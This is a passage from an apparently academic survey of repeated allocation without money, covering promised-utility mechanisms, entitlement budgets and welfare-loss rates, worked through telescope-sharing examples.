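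The starting promise must still be below the first best. If the designer promised 222 to each group, the total of 444 would stay constant under the update. Even a fully informed designer can deliver 444 only by weighting the groups equally, which gives both the same expected utility. After the first night with different reports, the promises would be unequal and their total would be too high to deliver. Starting with a total of 400 leaves some slack. That total grows by about 0.60 in interest overnight, while the groups expect to receive 0.67 from the telescope, so the total promised shrinks slightly and the promises move inwards.

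This movement has to more than offset the curvature of the edge. When one promise rises and the other falls, the pair moves along a straight line, and the edge curves away from it by an amount proportional to the square of the step. When agents are patient, the nightly steps are small and their squares are much smaller, so the designer needs little slack and the welfare loss shrinks in proportion to 1 − δ.

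### When a promise runs low

The designer's debt eventually shrinks so much that a high report would make a group's promise negative. To prevent this, Balseiro and colleagues set a minimum promise, which is about 33 for the telescope groups when δ is 0.9985. Once either group's promise falls below the minimum, the designer stops using reports and gives each group the telescope with a fixed probability chosen to deliver its promise, so the promises stay constant from then on.

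A promise of 33 is worth 0.05 per night, and an average night is worth 0.5, so a group at the minimum gets one night in ten. By then the other group's promise is usually not much larger, so the telescope sits idle on roughly three nights in four, forever, although opening it would cost nothing. Honest reporting was optimal in the earlier rounds only because the designer would later deliver what it owed and no more.

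With three or more agents, the designer can stop using reports one agent at a time. When an agent's promise falls below the minimum, the designer gives that agent fixed odds and runs the weighted rule among the others for the remaining share of the nights. If another promise falls below the minimum, the designer repeats the step with one fewer active agent.

Blanchard and Jaillet improve both parts of this design. When an agent's weight is close to zero, the update formula divides by a number close to zero, which can make that agent's promise jump. To avoid this, their version for three or more agents has only the two agents with the largest weights absorb the changes caused by other agents' reports. They also extend the set of allowed promises to include every promise that fixed odds can deliver. In their simulations for two agents, the promises slowly drift towards the edge of the fixed-odds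 set, where the designer hands out every night but ignores the agents' values. Some drift of this kind also occurs with a single user. Guo and Hörner (2015) found in *Dynamic Mechanisms without Money* that efficiency declines over time under the optimal rule for that case.

### A balance with a changing exchange rate

Balseiro and colleagues compare promises to scrip, a private currency that members of a group use to trade favours or resources. Scrip systems usually charge a fixed amount for the good, but the amount of promised utility a participant gives up to win it depends on how much the designer currently owes everyone.

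Suppose the designer owes the first telescope group 240 and the second 146. The rule then gives them weights in the ratio 4 to 3, so the second group wins only if three quarters of its report exceeds the first group's report. If the first group reports 0.5, it takes the telescope whenever the second group's value is below 0.67. The second group loses 0.22 on average as a result, and the designer adds 0.22 to its promise but subtracts only 0.17 from the first group's. (Both promises also include adjustments that don't depend on the report.) The amounts differ because, by changing who gets the telescope, the designer can give the second group four units of utility for every three it takes from the first.

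When credits have fixed prices, a credit is worth the same whichever group holds it, so a group that is short of credits has to scale down its own reports. Under the promised-utility rule, the group reports its full value and the designer scales it down. The two systems can lead to similar allocations on a given night, but under the second the designer does the calculation that a skilled bidder would otherwise do. This applies the revelation principle, and it favours users who have no time to work out a bidding strategy.

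In *Competitive repeated allocation without payments*, Guo, Conitzer and Reeves had earlier used artificial payments that imitate real ones to turn one-round mechanisms with money into repeated mechanisms without it. When every value is either high or low and the discount factor meets certain restrictions, their mechanism achieves 94 percent of the best result possible with payments. Balseiro and colleagues add a rule whose loss approaches zero as agents become more patient.

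### How it compares with the first best and with quotas

Balseiro and colleagues simulated their mechanism for two agents at two levels of patience and plotted 100 paths of promised utility for each level. The table combines their results with the discount factors that Gurkan reports.

| Discount factor | Starting promise as a share of the first best | Average rounds before fixed odds |
|---|---|---|
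| 0.9969 | 80% | 409 |
| 0.9985 | 90% | 1,396 |

Welfare per round stays close to the first best until the fixed odds begin, then drops sharply. The starting promise accounts for both phases. Because the designer keeps its promises exactly, total discounted welfare is 80 percent of the first best in one case and 90 percent in the other.

These figures are modest, because a coin toss already gives the two telescope groups 75 percent. With a discount factor of 0.9969, the mechanism removes only a fifth of the coin toss's loss. Part of this weakness comes from conservative constants in the proof. When Blanchard and Jaillet simulated their own version with a discount factor of 0.99, it still worked with a quarter of the original safety margin, and the promises stayed near the efficient edge for about the first 500 rounds.

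The comparison with quotas is proved mathematically. To use quotas without a last round, Balseiro and colleagues divide time into cycles and give each agent a fresh set of reports for each one. Longer cycles force agents to lie less often, but they also let a rival make all its high reports early, when nights carry more weight, and leave the other agent the less valuable nights. The cycles must therefore lengthen as agents become more patient but stay short compared with 1/(1 − δ), which is about 667 nights when δ is 0.9985.

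For agents with two possible values, Balseiro and colleagues prove that the loss from such quotas cannot shrink faster than √(1 − δ). If 1 − δ shrinks tenfold, the quota loss shrinks at best about threefold, while the loss from their own mechanism for continuous values shrinks about tenfold.

A rule with a faster rate can still lose more at a given level of patience. The telescope groups with values of 1 and 4 lose about 2 percent of the first best under a 100-night quota if they report as truthfully as the quota allows. The promised-utility rule loses 10 percent when δ is 0.9985. The comparison is rough because the values are distributed differently and the quota figure ignores discounting, but a designer whose agents are only moderately patient should calculate both losses before choosing the rule with the better rate.

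### What the designer must know, commit to and explain

The designer needs to know the distribution of every agent's values to calculate the weights, the charges and the value of a promise, and small errors can change behaviour a great deal. Suppose the designer believes that the second group's values are spread evenly between 0 and 1, but they are usually higher, so that a report of r by the first group wins with probability r² instead of r. The designer still charges r²/2. If a unit of promise is still worth one unit of utility, the first group gains r²(v − 1/2) from reporting r, so it should report 1 when its value is above 1/2 and 0 when it is below. The second group then loses its own reason to be honest, because it can no longer expect honest reports from the first.

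Designers without money are unlikely to know agents' value distributions exactly. *Robust Equilibria in Shared Resource Allocation via Strengthening Border's Theorem* (2025) cites an argument by Gorokh, Banerjee and Iyer that exact distributions are hard to know when different agents' utilities cannot be compared. In the repeated mechanism of *Prior-free Collusion-proof Dynamic Mechanisms* (2025), agents instead report their own distributions as well as their values, and an honest agent can secure a certain level of utility even if all the others collude against it. This guarantee does not ensure that total welfare reaches the first best.

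Values also need to be independent across rounds. If a high value tonight made a high value tomorrow more likely, a group that had lied about tonight would value the same promise differently from an honest group. Balseiro and colleagues note that the designer would then need a second account for each agent, to track what a liar could expect. Regular seasonal changes are easier to handle. Blanchard and Jaillet expect that a designer could treat each full cycle of seasons as one unit, but they leave this extension for later work.

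Commitment is harder than with credits because the rule eventually requires waste. After about four years of nightly allocation, a telescope committee following the original version would have to leave a working telescope idle most of the time. Both groups would ask the committee to cancel the old accounts and start again, and the committee would want to agree. But if the groups foresaw this, a low promise would no longer worry them, and they would have less reason to be honest from the start. Blanchard and Jaillet's version reduces the temptation to restart because the telescope stays in use, but everyone would still prefer a fresh start to permanent fixed odds.

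The rule would also be hard to defend to its users. When the two promises are equal, a group that wins with a report of 0.9 against 0.1 loses 0.4 from its promise, before interest and the usual repayment. If it wins with 0.9 against 0.8, it loses only 0.085. A group therefore loses less by beating a rival that badly wanted the night than by beating one that hardly cared, which is the reverse of a second-price auction. The charges are correct on average, but few astronomers would consider them fair on a particular night.

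Reports must also stay secret, because honesty is optimal only on average over what the other groups might report. If a group with value 0.9 learned that its rival would report 0.5, it could report 0.51, still win, and reduce its charge from 0.405 to 0.13. Balseiro and colleagues leave open whether a designer can approach the first best with a rule that makes honesty optimal each night whatever the others report.

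The designer can at least make the accounts easy to check. In the model of Balseiro and colleagues, the designer publishes all reports and allocations after each round, so any group can recalculate its own balance. Users would also only need to be told to report their true value. Even so, Dai and colleagues credit simplicity for the practical success of artificial currencies in course allocation and food banks. A student can see what 100 points will buy at last year's prices, whereas a promise of 200 units of future utility is meaningful only to a user who trusts the designer's model.

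## The best budget for one user when each unit is costly to supply

A claim can be wasteful even when nobody else wants the good, because supplying it takes staff time or money. Hospital patients, for example, like a nurse's attention whether or not they need it urgently, and a nurse who answers every call has no time for other work. Guo and Hörner (2020), in *Dynamic Allocation without Money*, derive the best rule for allocating such a good to a single agent. Their result holds at a given level of patience, whereas most of the results so far describe what happens as agents become more patient or the horizon grows.

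In each round, the agent's value for the good is either low, l, or high, h, and supplying it costs c, which lies between l and h. The agent always wants the good, but the designer wants to supply it only when the value is high. The designer maximises surplus, the agent's value minus the cost, so value and cost must be in the same units. The designer can commit to a rule but never observes the true value, even afterwards. For now, values are independent across rounds and high with probability q, so the average value is μ = qh + (1 − q)l.

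### Two rounds

Guo and Hörner start with an example in which the value is 1 or 3 with equal chance and the cost is 2.25. In a single round the designer supplies nothing, because the average value of 2 is below the cost.

With two rounds, the designer could give the agent one token. An agent with a high value spends it in the first round, for a surplus of 0.75. An agent with a low value keeps it and gets a good worth 2 on average in the second round, for a loss of 0.25. The expected surplus is 0.25.

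The token rewards the agent more than necessary for waiting. An agent with a low value gives up 1 and expects 2 in return, so a half chance of the second unit would be enough. If the designer offers that chance instead, the loss-making delivery happens half as often and expected surplus rises to 0.31. The first best is 0.75, so most of the possible surplus is still lost with two rounds, but the optimal rule for a longer horizon uses the same idea.

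### Deriving the rule

Suppose there is no last round, and let B be the total discounted utility that the designer has promised the agent, as in the promised-utility method. After this round's report, the promise becomes B_h if the agent claims the good and B_l if it does not.

First, the designer should supply the good when the value is high and withhold it when the value is low, for as long as the promise allows, because a high-value round is the best time to honour part of the promise.

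Second, an agent with a low value should be exactly indifferent between claiming and forgoing. The designer's surplus is a concave function of the promise, because otherwise the designer could raise it by offering a fair lottery between two promises. Any gap between B_h and B_l beyond what honesty requires therefore lowers expected surplus. This gives

l + δB_h = δB_l,

and promise-keeping gives

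B = q(h + δB_h) + (1 − q)δB_l.

Together they imply

B_h = (B − μ)/δ and B_l = (B − μ + l)/δ.

The first formula also describes what would happen if the agent took the good every night. Guo and Hörner therefore express the promise as an entitlement, the number of units the agent may unconditionally claim in a row. If the agent claims tonight's unit, its entitlement falls by one. If it forgoes the unit, it still loses that unit, but the designer adds new ones to the end of the entitlement. A fraction of a unit means a chance of getting it.

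### A short sequence

Suppose one research group values each night on a telescope at 1 or 4 with equal chance, opening the telescope costs 2 per night, and δ is 0.9. The first best yields an average surplus of 1 per night, while opening every night yields 0.5.

The group is entitled to 14 nights and values tonight at 4. It claims the night and has 13 left. The next two nights are worth 1 each, so it forgoes them, and its entitlement rises to 13.6 and then 14.4. The fourth night is worth 4, so the group claims it and its entitlement falls to 13.4.

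The size of the reward depends on how much the group already has:

| Entitlement tonight | Tomorrow if the group claims | Tomorrow if it forgoes |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 4 | 4.7 |
| 14 | 13 | 14.8 |
| 20 | 19 | 22.8 |
| 30 | 29 | 56.3 |
| 31 | 30 | unlimited |

A group entitled to 14 nights earns 1.8 more nights by forgoing tonight than by claiming it. These extra nights come after the first 13, so the group discounts them heavily. If claiming tonight is worth 1, the first extra night is worth 0.57 and the 0.8 chance of a second is worth 0.43, so together they equal the value of claiming. With 30 nights, the extra nights are so far off that the designer must add 27 of them. With 31, even promising every later night is not quite enough, so the designer also gives the group a small chance of the telescope tonight. Below about 8.7 nights, the entitlement shrinks whether the group claims or forgoes.

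The 2015 version of the paper describes the same rule as an account with two charges. In the telescope example, the group starts with a balance and pays 1.5 every night, plus 1 if it uses the telescope. The remaining balance earns 11 percent interest overnight. At a balance of 15, which corresponds to 8.7 nights, the interest exactly covers the fixed charge. Guo and Hörner call an agent below this level "in the red" and one above it "in the black".

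The price of a claim is the low value, 1. The cost of opening the telescope affects only the starting balance, not either charge. The best starting balance is about 14.4 nights if opening costs 2, and about 12.9 if it costs 3.

### Why a stock of tokens does worse

A stock of tokens fixes the total number of nights in advance, so the group chooses only which nights it gets. Under the entitlement rule, the group's reports also affect how many nights it gets.

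Suppose the group has five more high-value nights than expected. With tokens, it must go without the telescope on five later nights worth 4 each. With the account, it loses 5 units of utility for the five extra claims. The designer would have delivered those units on nights worth 4, so the group misses the equivalent of only 1.25 high-value nights. If the group instead has five fewer high-value nights than expected, both schemes waste about five nights by opening the telescope for work worth 1. Over a long season without discounting, the loss in this example is about half as large with the best starting balance as with the best stock of tokens.

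The 2015 version also states that the loss shrinks in proportion to 1 − δ under the optimal rule, compared with √(1 − δ) for tokens. The telescope example does not match this. Under the optimal charges, the loss is about 6 percent of the first best when δ is 0.9 and about 2 percent when δ is 0.99, so dividing 1 − δ by ten divides the loss by only about three. The starting balance has to be based on the expected number of low-value nights, and chance variation in their discounted share shrinks only in proportion to √(1 − δ). With two possible values, the optimal rule therefore has a smaller loss than tokens at each level of patience, but its loss does not shrink at a faster rate.

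### Forever or never again

The group's entitlement cannot settle at a fixed level. To keep the group's reports honest, tomorrow's promise must be higher after the group forgoes a night than after it claims one, so every report moves the balance. Interest then magnifies the movement, because the group spends 2 a night on average, and a balance above 20 earns more than that while a balance below 20 earns less.

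Eventually the balance reaches one of two limits. If it falls to zero, the designer never opens the telescope for the group again. If it reaches 25, the value of having every future night, the designer opens the telescope every night forever. Starting from 14 nights, the balance would reach zero after fourteen claims in a row, or 25 after nine forgone nights in a row. Until the balance gets close to a limit, the designer opens the telescope exactly when the group's value is high.

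Guo and Hörner calculate the odds from the slope of the designer's surplus, which is how much the surplus changes when the designer promises the agent one more unit of utility. When the promise is close to zero, the designer can deliver the extra unit on high-value nights. Each gives the group 4 and adds 2 to the surplus, so the slope is 0.5. When the group already has nearly every night, only low-value nights are left to add. Each gives the group 1 and lowers the surplus by 1, so the slope is −1.

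Under the optimal rule, tonight's slope equals the expected slope tomorrow. The designer starts at the promise that maximises surplus, where the slope is zero, so the final slopes must also average zero. The group therefore ends with nothing with probability 2/3 and with every night with probability 1/3. In general,

P(never)/P(forever) = [(c − l)/l] / [(h − c)/h].

If opening the telescope costs 3 instead of 2, the group ends with nothing eight times out of nine. Neither the discount factor nor the frequency of high values affects these odds, though more patient agents reach one of the two outcomes later.

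Both outcomes are wasteful. At a cost of 2, even opening the telescope every night would be better than closing it, yet the designer usually ends up closing it. The rule is still optimal because the waste comes late and is heavily discounted. Total discounted surplus equals that from a constant surplus of about 0.94 per night, compared with 0.5 for the best rule that ignores reports.

The same split occurs when values come from a continuous range, as long as the lowest possible value is above zero. If it is zero, the agent always ends with nothing. The optimal rule for a continuous range is harder to run, because the designer must give the agent an intermediate chance of getting the good at some values.

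### What money would change

If the group could pay, the designer would achieve the first best immediately by charging it 2 for each night, because the group would then claim only the nights worth 4.

Guo and Hörner compare their result with a model by Battaglini (2005), which has the same two values but a seller who wants to maximise revenue. In Battaglini's model, efficiency rises over time. Once the buyer first reports a high value, it gets the efficient allocation forever, and even if it never reports one, the inefficiency fades. The buyer is tempted to understate its value in order to pay less, so the seller has to leave a high-value buyer some profit. But the seller can charge in advance for profits in the distant future, because the buyer's current value is little help in predicting them, so it has no reason to distort distant rounds. Without money, the designer can reward restraint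 today only by changing later allocations, so the distortions accumulate at the end.

The contrast comes partly from the different goals, since a designer who wanted efficiency could charge the agent the cost. In an intermediate case, the designer can pay the agent but not charge it, and counts each payment as a loss. The 2015 version shows that this designer never uses money if c − l is less than l. Supplying the good to a low-value agent wastes c − l, while paying the agent to go without it costs l. If opening the telescope costs 3, opening it on a low-value night wastes 2, but the group would accept 1 to give up the night, so some payments would be worthwhile.

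### When needs persist

A research group with an urgent project this week will probably still have it next week. Guo and Hörner model this by making tomorrow's value more likely to be high if today's is high. A single figure for promised utility is then no longer enough, as with the promised-utility rule for several agents. An entitlement to a number of nights in a row has a clear meaning whatever the group's value is today, so the 2020 version treats it as more natural than a budget in utility.

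Persistence makes honesty more expensive. A group with a low value expects the next few nights to be worth little too, so the designer has to offer more of them. In the two-round example, with values of 1 and 3 and a cost of 2.25, the effect is as follows:

| Chance that the value stays the same | Chance of a second-round unit after forgoing | Surplus under the optimal rule | Surplus with the best number of tokens |
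|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 0.31 | 0.25 |
| 70% | 63% | 0.17 | 0.05 |
| 80% | 71% | 0.07 | 0 |

At 80 percent, a designer limited to tokens would do best to offer none. Above about 86 percent, the optimal rule offers nothing either.

Persistence also explains why the designer adds new units at the end of the entitlement. The further away a night is, the less today's low value affects how much the group expects to value it. Discounting aside, the designer therefore needs fewer extra nights to reward restraint when the entitlement is already long.

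In the infinite version, larger rewards push the entitlement to one of its limits sooner. Guo and Hörner prove that surplus falls as values become more persistent when time is continuous, and find the same pattern numerically when time is divided into rounds. If values never change, the designer cannot use future nights to separate the two types of agent, and either always supplies the good or never does.

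The agent, however, may gain from persistence. When its value never changes, the designer supplies every unit if the average value exceeds the cost, which is the agent's best possible outcome. If the average value is below the cost, the agent gets nothing. The agent's utility need not consistently rise or fall as persistence increases.

The harm comes from positive correlation, not from predictability as such. If high and low values alternated perfectly, the designer could let the agent choose either all the odd rounds or all the even ones. A sufficiently patient agent would choose the high-value rounds, which gives the first best.

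### Would the designer keep its word?

The threat to refuse an agent forever is hard to believe because both sides could gain by starting again. The permanent fixed odds of the promised-utility rule are hard to believe for the same reason. Once the telescope group's balance reaches zero, a fresh entitlement would give the group about 1.95 per night instead of nothing, and the designer would expect a surplus of 0.94.

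The opposite promise, to supply every future night, would survive renegotiation, because a group that has secured those nights gets 2.5 per night and would refuse to start again. But a designer who can change the rules alone may still be tempted to break the promise. The temptation is strongest when the cost exceeds the average value, because the designer then makes an average loss every night.

Guo and Hörner suggest that a designer who expects to renegotiate should set a minimum promise above zero. The balance cannot fall below this minimum, so the designer never shuts the agent out for good. The agent could still end up being supplied forever. The restriction cannot raise surplus above the optimum under full commitment, but it makes the rule more credible.

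The 2020 version reaches a similar arrangement for a lender whose borrower might default. The lender stops lending when the borrower's entitlement to future loans becomes very small, and resumes after letting it build up again. A telescope committee seems much more able to enforce such a temporary suspension than a permanent ban.

A designer who cannot commit at all cannot credibly promise to supply the user forever. In *Repeated delegation*, Lipnowski and Ramos (2020) study an organisation that relies on a biased agent to assess projects. The organisation can reward restraint by allowing some bad projects later, but it cannot commit to doing so indefinitely. The best equilibria use a capital budget with two regimes, and the agent loses autonomy over time. Guo and Hörner note that the organisation in this model eventually stops delegating to the agent. Permanent exclusion can be sustained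 in equilibrium without commitment because this only requires that neither side can gain by deviating alone, and an agent that has lost its authority cannot restart the relationship by itself.

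## The trade-off between exact incentive compatibility and welfare

For a single agent, the designer can calculate the best rule at any level of patience. With several agents this is usually too hard, so researchers study how quickly the smallest possible welfare loss shrinks as agents become more patient or the number of rounds grows. This rate depends on whether truthful reporting must be exactly optimal, and on how often the agents value the good equally or nearly so.

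### How fast the loss can shrink

Blanchard and Jaillet require exact Bayesian incentive compatibility in every round. The table gives the order of the smallest possible loss per round under this requirement. The last column evaluates the formulas at T = 10,000, but it shows only rough magnitudes because the formulas omit constant factors.

| Agents' values | No last round, discount factor δ | T rounds | T = 10,000 |
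|---|---|---|---|
| Any bounded distributions | at most √(1 − δ) | between 1/T and 1/√T | 0.0001 to 0.01 |
| Smooth (no value in the range too rare or too common) | 1 − δ | between 1/T and (log T)/T | 0.0001 to 0.0009 |
| Discrete, without ties | √(1 − δ) | 1/√T | 0.01 |
| Intermediate case, with rare near-ties | (1 − δ)^(3/4) | 1/T^(3/4), up to log factors | 0.001 |
| Frequent exact ties | at most (1 − δ)·e^(−c/√(1 − δ)), for some c > 0 | between 1/T and (log T)/T | 0.0001 to 0.0009 |

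The upper bounds in the first row hold for any number of agents. The lower bounds do not apply when the designer can reach the first best in a single round, for example because one agent always has the highest value.

An allocation problem repeated for T rounds behaves much like an infinitely repeated one with discount factor δ = 1 − 1/T, so 10,000 rounds correspond to δ = 0.9999. The main difference is that in the last round the designer has no future rounds to give or withhold. It therefore loses a fixed amount of welfare in that round, and the average loss per round cannot shrink faster than 1/T.

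### When ties are common

Suppose two research groups share a telescope. Under any truthful scheme without money, a group that claims it tonight must expect less later, so the designer eventually has to change who gets some other night. This doesn't reduce welfare if both groups value that night equally.

Suppose both groups value each night at 1 or 4 with equal chance, so they tie on half of all nights. The designer can give each night to the group with the higher report. If the reports are equal, the group that reported the lower value the night before gets it. If those earlier reports were also equal, a coin toss decides.

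Reporting 4 instead of 1 raises a group's chance of winning tonight by one half, which is worth 0.5 to a group with value 1 and 2 to a group with value 4. But reporting 4 also lowers the group's chance of winning a tie tomorrow by one half. A tie occurs half the time and a tied night is worth 2.5 on average, so the group gives up 0.5 × 0.5 × 2.5 = 0.625. This loss is more than 0.5 but less than 2, so a group does best to report its true value.

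The telescope always goes to a group with the highest value. If there is no last night, the loss is zero when δ is at least 0.8, because 0.625δ is then at least 0.5. This is better than the exponentially small bound in the table, which also covers cases where ties are too rare to settle every debt the next night.

With T nights, the designer can give the last night to the group that made the lower report on the night before it, again tossing a coin if the reports were equal. This rule loses only 0.75, all on the last night, and no exactly truthful rule can avoid that loss. Over 10,000 nights, a quota would lose about 60.

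### When ties never occur

Suppose the second group's values are 2 or 5 instead. The first group should win only when its value is 4 and the second group's is 2, so the first best gives the first group an average value of 1 per night and the second group 3.

To settle a debt to the first group, the designer must give it a night that it values at 4 and its rival values at 5. This loses 1 unit of welfare for every 4 units settled. To collect a debt from the first group, the designer must give its rival a night that the rival values at 2 and the first group values at 4. This loses 2 units of welfare for every 4 units collected.

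These debts accumulate. For the first group to be honest, its expected future utility must be at least 0.5 lower after a report of 4 than after a report of 1. Each report therefore moves the group's account up or down by at least 0.25 relative to the average. After 10,000 nights, either the designer or the group owes the other about 20 units on average. Settling 20 units reduces welfare by 5 if the designer owes them and by 10 if the group does. Both the balance and the welfare loss from settling it grow with √T.

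Blanchard and Jaillet's theorem for discrete values applies to both examples. It requires that the designer cannot reach the first best in one round. The designer could do so only if one agent's value were never below any other's, or in certain hierarchies where some agents sometimes have value zero, and neither is true here. The loss then depends on whether every agent whose reports matter sometimes ties with another for the highest value. In the first example, the groups tie at 1 on a quarter of nights and at 4 on another quarter, so the fast rate applies. In the second, the designer needs both groups' reports but the groups never tie, so the loss per night is of order √(1 − δ) or 1/√T.

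With two possible values, the loss from the repeated quotas that Balseiro and colleagues studied cannot shrink faster than √(1 − δ). Quotas are still a good choice when values never tie, because no other exactly truthful rule has a faster rate and a better rule could improve only the constant. When ties are common, another exactly truthful rule can have a faster rate.

The single-user problem, in which each unit costs c to supply, follows the same pattern. It is equivalent to a contest between the user and a second agent whose value is always c and known to the designer. Blanchard and Jaillet note that their results also hold when the designer can see some agents' values. Since c lies strictly between the user's two possible values, ties never occur and the loss must be of order √(1 − δ). This agrees with the telescope calculation, where dividing 1 − δ by ten divided the loss by about three.

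The distinction between ties and no ties is sharp only in the limit. If the second group's values were 1.01 and 4.01, the groups would never tie exactly, and they would fall in the theorem's slow class. But the designer could keep the rule for ties by treating 1 and 1.01 as equal, and 4 and 4.01 as equal. This would lose 0.01 on a quarter of nights, or about 25 units over 10,000 nights, compared with the 60 lost under a quota.

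### The shape of the frontier

These differences are easier to see on a graph with one group's average utility on each axis. The frontier is the set of best combinations that a designer who saw all values could deliver. Rewarding one group by giving the other less moves the outcome along this frontier, and the welfare loss depends on the frontier's shape near the first best.

- With values of 1 or 4 for both groups, the frontier is flat between (2.25, 1) and (1, 2.25). Every point on this stretch has the same total of 3.25, so moving along it is free.
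- With 1 or 4 against 2 or 5, the frontier has a corner at (1, 3). Moving 0.01 per night to the first group lowers the total by 0.0025.
- With values spread evenly between 0 and 1, the frontier is a smooth curve through (1/3, 1/3). Moving an amount x from one group to the other lowers the total by about 1.5x², so moving 0.01 costs only 0.00015.

On a smooth curve, the designer can greatly reduce the welfare loss from a debt by settling it in small pieces. If it spreads a debt of 1 over the n remaining nights, it moves 1/n each night and loses about 1.5/n² of welfare each time, or 1.5/n in total. At a corner, splitting the debt doesn't reduce the loss, because the loss is proportional to the amount moved.

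A new debt arises every night. These debts partly cancel, and the losses from what remains add up roughly like 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/T, which grows like log T. This rough argument gives a loss per night of order (log T)/T. Blanchard and Jaillet prove that the true order for two agents with evenly spread values lies between 1/T and (log T)/T, and they conjecture that it is (log T)/T.

Their general proof fits a disc inside the frontier (or a ball, if there are more than two agents). The designer can keep every promise inside a disc of radius r if the gap between the disc and the frontier is at least

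C(1 − δ)/(δr),

where C depends on the agents and their values but not on δ. As in the promised-utility rule, the promises must drift inwards fast enough to offset the curvature of the edge. The drift is about 1 − δ times the gap, and the curvature takes away about (1 − δ)²/r, so the gap must be at least of order (1 − δ)/r.

The designer therefore wants a large disc close to the first best. Where the frontier is smooth, a disc of fixed size can touch it, and the necessary gap shrinks in proportion to 1 − δ. Only a small disc fits near a corner, and its distance from the corner is proportional to its radius r. The total loss is of order r + (1 − δ)/r, which is smallest when r is about √(1 − δ), so the loss at a corner is also of order √(1 − δ). Along a flat stretch, Blanchard and Jaillet join arcs of increasingly large circles, and the gap becomes exponentially small. They also prove that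 promises beyond a disc are unachievable if the gap is too small, and the critical gap has the same form as the necessary gap. No mechanism can therefore beat the rates for smooth curves and corners.

In cases between a smooth curve and a corner, near-ties exist but are rare. Suppose one agent has value 1/2 or 3/2 with equal chance, and the other has a value x between 0 and 1 with density 2|1 − 2x|, which falls to zero at 1/2. The chance that the second agent's value exceeds 1/2 by less than a proportion η shrinks like η². In general, if the chance of such near-ties shrinks like η^p for both agents, the loss is of order (1 − δ) to the power (1 + 1/p)/2. With p = 2 the power is 3/4, as in the table. Blanchard and Jaillet illustrate this case with the density 3(1 − 2x)², but that density gives p = 3 and a power of 2/3.

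### More than two agents

The promised-utility rule of Balseiro and colleagues already achieved a welfare loss of order 1 − δ for two agents with smooth distributions. They also proved that no exactly truthful mechanism can make the loss shrink faster when the two agents' values follow the same distribution. Their proof shows that a loss of this order remains even when the designer can see one agent's values.

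Their bound for n agents was much weaker, of order (1 − δ)^(1/(n+4)). With three agents, 1 − δ would have to shrink by a factor of 128 to halve this bound. Blanchard and Jaillet achieve order 1 − δ for any number of agents, so the slow rate came from the earlier mechanism and its analysis, not from the number of agents.

They also give a condition for the rate 1 − δ that does not require smooth distributions. Draw an arrow from agent i to agent j if j often has the highest value while i's value is almost as high. The designer can then make j repay a debt with little loss of welfare by giving i a night that j would have won. The rate is achievable if the designer can divide the agents into sets of at least two, with a path of arrows from every member of a set to every other member. Artificial currencies and promises therefore suit users whose needs overlap. Rewarding or punishing a telescope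 group whose values never come close to anyone else's loses a lot of welfare, however patient everyone is.

### What the designer gains by tolerating small lies

The credit schemes in *From Monetary to Nonmonetary Mechanism Design via Artificial Currencies* relax the requirement of exact truth. With discrete values, Blanchard and Jaillet compare the two standards as follows:

| Requirement | Welfare loss per round | Possible gain from lying per round | With T = 10,000 |
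|---|---|---|---|
| Truth approximately optimal | order 1/T | up to order √((log T)/T) | loss 0.0001, gain up to 0.03 |
| Truth exactly optimal, values without ties | order 1/√T | none | loss 0.01 |

With constants omitted, relaxing exact incentive compatibility reduces the welfare loss from 0.01 to 0.0001. But the smaller loss assumes that agents report honestly, even though each could gain up to 0.03 by misreporting, which is more than the loss under exact incentive compatibility.

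A quota with some slack illustrates this trade-off. In the earlier example with groups whose values are 1 or 4 and 2 or 5, a strict quota makes each group report its higher value on exactly 5,000 of 10,000 nights. If the groups are otherwise honest, the false reports this forces reduce total welfare by about 60 units. If the designer instead lets each group report its higher value up to 5,150 times, an honest group will almost never run out, because the extra 150 reports are three standard deviations of its number of high-value nights. The welfare loss then nearly disappears.

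An honest group will also finish with about 150 unused high reports. If the second group uses them on nights it values at 2, it wins 75 nights that it should have lost. It gains 150 units, or 0.5 percent of its utility for the season. The first group loses 4 units on each of those nights, a total of 300 units, or 3 percent of its utility. If both groups use up their spare reports, the total welfare loss is about 225, almost four times the loss under the strict quota. The looser quota is better only if the groups use less than about a quarter of their spare reports.

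### When a small gain matters

Few astronomers would plan every report by hand to gain 0.5 percent, but a program could look for that gain every night with almost no effort.

A longer season can make lying more or less tempting, depending on the effort it takes. The possible gain per night shrinks as the season gets longer, but the possible total grows like √(T log T). With constants omitted, this is about 300 units over 10,000 nights and 3,700 over a million. An agent that has to work out a good strategy only once therefore has more reason to do so in a longer season. If lying takes the same effort every night, a longer season makes it less worthwhile.

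The usual measure of approximate incentive compatibility limits what a liar can gain but leaves out the harm to others. In the quota example, the honest group lost twice as much as the liar gained. A food-bank network might accept a small loss of total welfare but object to a rule under which members who exploit it gain at the expense of honest ones.

A practical weakness of exact incentive compatibility is that truthful reporting is exactly optimal only if the designer's model is exactly right. Blanchard and Jaillet think near-optimal rules require precise knowledge of the frontier around the first best, and therefore of how the agents' values are distributed. To choose a target for the slower general rate of √(1 − δ) or 1/√T, the designer needs only an estimate of each agent's utility under the first best, which they compare to the estimate needed to set a credit budget. A designer with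 only rough data may therefore have to settle for the slower rate even if the agents' values often tie.

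## What one participant can secure whatever the others do

Nearly all the results so far assume that every agent plays its equilibrium strategy. Real rivals may make mistakes or collude against one agent. In the all-pay auction for the telescope, for example, two groups could cut a truthful third group's utility by a quarter by taking turns. An agent about to join a credit scheme may therefore want to know what it can secure whatever the others do.

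### Ideal utility and its ceiling

Gorokh and colleagues measure such guarantees against an agent's ideal utility, the most it could get while leaving the other agents their shares. Let V be the agent's value in a round, and let ρ(V) be the probability that it wins with that value. If its fair share is α, its ideal utility per round is

v* = max E[V·ρ(V)], subject to E[ρ(V)] ≤ α.

An agent reaches its ideal utility by winning its best rounds, up to a fraction α of all rounds. Suppose ten research groups with equal shares (α = 0.1) use a telescope for 600 nights, and their values for a night are spread evenly between 0 and 1. A group's best 60 nights are worth 0.95 each on average, so its ideal utility is 57. The first best would give it about 55, or 96 percent of that.

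A strategy is λ-robust if it secures at least a fraction λ of the agent's ideal utility whatever the others do, even if they share information and coordinate. If every agent has a λ-robust strategy, every agent gets at least a fraction λ of its ideal utility in any equilibrium, because an agent getting less could gain by switching to its robust strategy.

No mechanism can guarantee everyone their full ideal utility. Suppose each of the ten groups independently has urgent work on one night in ten, at random, and no use for the telescope otherwise. If an urgent night is worth 1, each group's ideal utility is 0.1 per night, for a total of 1. But on 35 percent of nights (0.9 to the tenth power) no group has urgent work, so together they can average at most 0.65 per night. They therefore cannot all get more than 65 percent of their ideal utility, even if the designer knows every value in advance.

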